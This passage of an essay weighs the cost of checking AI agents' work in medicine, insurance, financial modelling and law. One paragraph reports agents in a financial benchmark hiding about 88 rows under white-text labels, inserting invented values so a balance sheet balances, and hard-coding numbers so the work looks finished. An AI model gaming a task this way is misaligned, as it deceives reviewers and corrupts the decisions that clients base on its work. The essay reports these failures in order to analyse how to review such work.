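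Suppose an agent's draft saves a doctor three minutes per note, net of the time she spends correcting it. At $100 an hour, that is $5 a note, so recovering Canvas Medical's recorded testing bill of about $117,000 would take roughly 23,400 notes. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day for 220 days a year writes 4,400 notes, so about five doctors would cover the bill in just over a year. Covering the model fees and engineering, which the bill mostly excludes, would take longer.

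Insurance forms can also usually wait. The insurance agent that Pan and colleagues described prepares requests for insurers to approve a treatment. Most of the agents in their interviews could work in the background, and some handled requests in hourly or overnight batches. A request that goes out the next morning can pass through several automatic checks without delaying anyone. Teams reported that even agents that take minutes finish ten times sooner than people do. That figure doesn't show how much of the doctor's time the agents saved or how many requests contained errors, so the argument for using agents on paperwork rests more on the nature of the work than on measured savings.

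The signature is also a weaker safeguard than it looks. At the software company, reviewers with twice as much to read approved about twice as many changes without writing a comment. A doctor with many fluent drafts to review may do something similar. The clinic can test this by giving doctors some old drafts with known errors and counting how many errors they catch. If they catch only half, the clinic should use that figure to estimate the residual failure rate.

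An insurer that uses an agent to decide claims needs to treat approvals and refusals differently. A wrong approval costs the insurer a known amount, whereas a wrong refusal can delay a patient's treatment, and the insurer may never find out about the mistake if the patient gives up. The insurer could let the agent approve routine claims up to a limit and send every proposed refusal to a claims handler, with the rule and document that support it.

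### Financial models: repair or rebuild?

A financial model is a large spreadsheet that forecasts a company's results or estimates its value. An expert may need several days to build one. Because each cell feeds into others, an error in one assumption can change the company's estimated value by hundreds of millions of dollars.

Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierFinance*, tested agents on 25 tasks of this kind. The test comes from S&P Global, which sells financial data, and its subsidiary Kensho. On ten of the tasks, experts graded models built by people and by two agents, and judged whether each was worth repairing or would be quicker to rebuild from scratch:

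| Builder | Average time | Average score | Quicker to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 18.3 hours | 77.2% | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.97 hours | 70.9% | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.71 hours | 61.8% | 6 of 10 |

The last column records the graders' opinions because nobody timed the repairs, but we can work out how quick they would have to be to save time. Grading took about 2.5 hours per model. If a firm used GPT-5.4, checked every model for that long and rebuilt two in ten, it would spend an average of 6.2 hours per model before repairing any of the others. It would still save time if the average repair took less than about 15 hours. With Opus 4.6, checking and rebuilding would take an average of 13.5 hours per model, and the average repair would have to take less than 12 hours.

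If a repair takes nine hours, about half as long as building the model, the firm would need 13.4 hours of expert time per model with GPT-5.4, compared with 18.3 without an agent. With Opus 4.6 it would need 17.1 hours, and saving 1.2 hours is hardly worthwhile. The AI fees of about $15 per task make almost no difference. Firms also review models that people build, which makes the comparison slightly more favourable to the agents.

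Checking may take longer than 2.5 hours, though, because some of the errors were hard to see. One agent replaced a standard spreadsheet function with about 88 hidden rows whose labels were in white text. In other cases, agents made a balance sheet balance by inserting invented values. They also often typed fixed numbers where formulas were needed, so a spreadsheet could look finished but fail to update when somebody changed an assumption. A reviewer who looks only at the final figures could miss all of these errors.

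An LLM judge rated the agents' work too highly, even with a detailed rubric that raised the correlation between its scores and the experts' from 0.20 to 0.62. A firm would therefore need experts for most of the testing. Grading a model takes an expert 2.5 hours, so grading the 299 needed to show a failure rate below 1% would take almost 750 hours. Few teams build that many models in a year, so it makes sense to have an expert check each one.

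Newer models have replaced both of the agents tested and would probably need fewer rebuilds. As models improve, the expert's checking time will make up more of the remaining cost. A firm can reduce that time by requiring the agent to give a source for every input, use formulas throughout and hide nothing. Ordinary software can check the last two requirements.

### Legal work

The argument for legal work rests on its similarity to financial modelling, not on measured savings. A lawyer also has to read a whole document closely to be sure of it, and a badly drafted clause may do no harm until the parties have a dispute years later. If a contract takes ten hours to draft and four to check, an agent can save at most six hours. It saves nothing once 60% of its drafts have to be redone, even if the other 40% need no changes.

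Some legal work is much easier to check. Suppose a property company wants the renewal dates from 5,000 leases. If the agent quotes the clause that contains each date, a clerk can confirm the answer in a minute. If finding a date without help takes four minutes, the company saves about 250 hours, less the time it takes to set up the agent. Here too the clerk has to look out for omissions, because a later amendment may have changed the date in a correctly quoted clause.

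A law firm can divide a single job in the same way. Somebody can look up each case cited in a court filing to confirm that it exists and contains the quoted words, but a lawyer must judge whether it supports the argument. The agent saves the most time when it searches and organises, and when the lawyer can reject a poor result quickly.

### When to use drafts, conventional software or people

A firm that moves its head office once in twenty years shouldn't write acceptance tests for an agent that compares leases, because it would use them too rarely to justify the fixed cost. It can still ask the agent for a draft comparison, as long as an employee can check the draft faster than they could write one and the agent can't sign anything. A paragraph of instructions is a sufficient specification, because the employee will notice if the draft leaves out the parking spaces and can ask for them.

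Drafting is a poor task to give an agent when the reader can't tell a good draft from a bad one. A small-firm owner who asks an agent for a tax plan may find it clear and convincing but be unable to judge whether it is legal. She would have to pay an adviser to check it, and the adviser may prefer to start again.

Conventional software is better than an agent when somebody can state the rules exactly and the inputs arrive in a fixed form. To calculate interest on late payments, a program needs an amount, a rate and two dates. It gives the same answer every time and costs almost nothing to run. Frequent changes don't matter much if they affect only numbers, such as the interest rate, because the firm can keep those numbers in a table that the program reads. An agent can help write the program, which the firm then checks once instead of checking an agent's answer on every payment.

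Fast-changing work that needs judgement is harder to automate. If each rule change costs $2,000 to specify and test, and the agent saves $8.50 per task, the firm needs about 235 tasks between changes just to pay for the updates. A sales team whose special offers change every week, and which handles 100 unusual requests a week, would save $850 a week and spend $2,000. Its manager can explain each new offer to the staff in a five-minute meeting, so the firm should leave the requests to the staff until the offers change less often.

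When an action can't be undone, the firm can have the agent prepare it and a person carry it out. For a large payment to a new supplier, the agent can collect the contract, the delivery record and the bank details, and the accountant can call the supplier on a known number before she releases the money. This works because the call is a reliable check she can make before the payment leaves. A decision to close a factory has no such check, because its results will take years to appear. An agent can collect the figures and their sources, but a manager's signature on the agent's recommendation would add little protection unless the manager had thought the decision through independently.

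Errors in physical products can be both late to appear and irreversible, since a fault may not show until thousands of customers own the product. According to Bussewitz, Ford said in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after its AI tools for quality control did not perform as expected. Ford still said AI had played an important part in its quality gains, alongside the engineers' expertise. It apparently found the tools useful but still needed people who had seen parts fail before.
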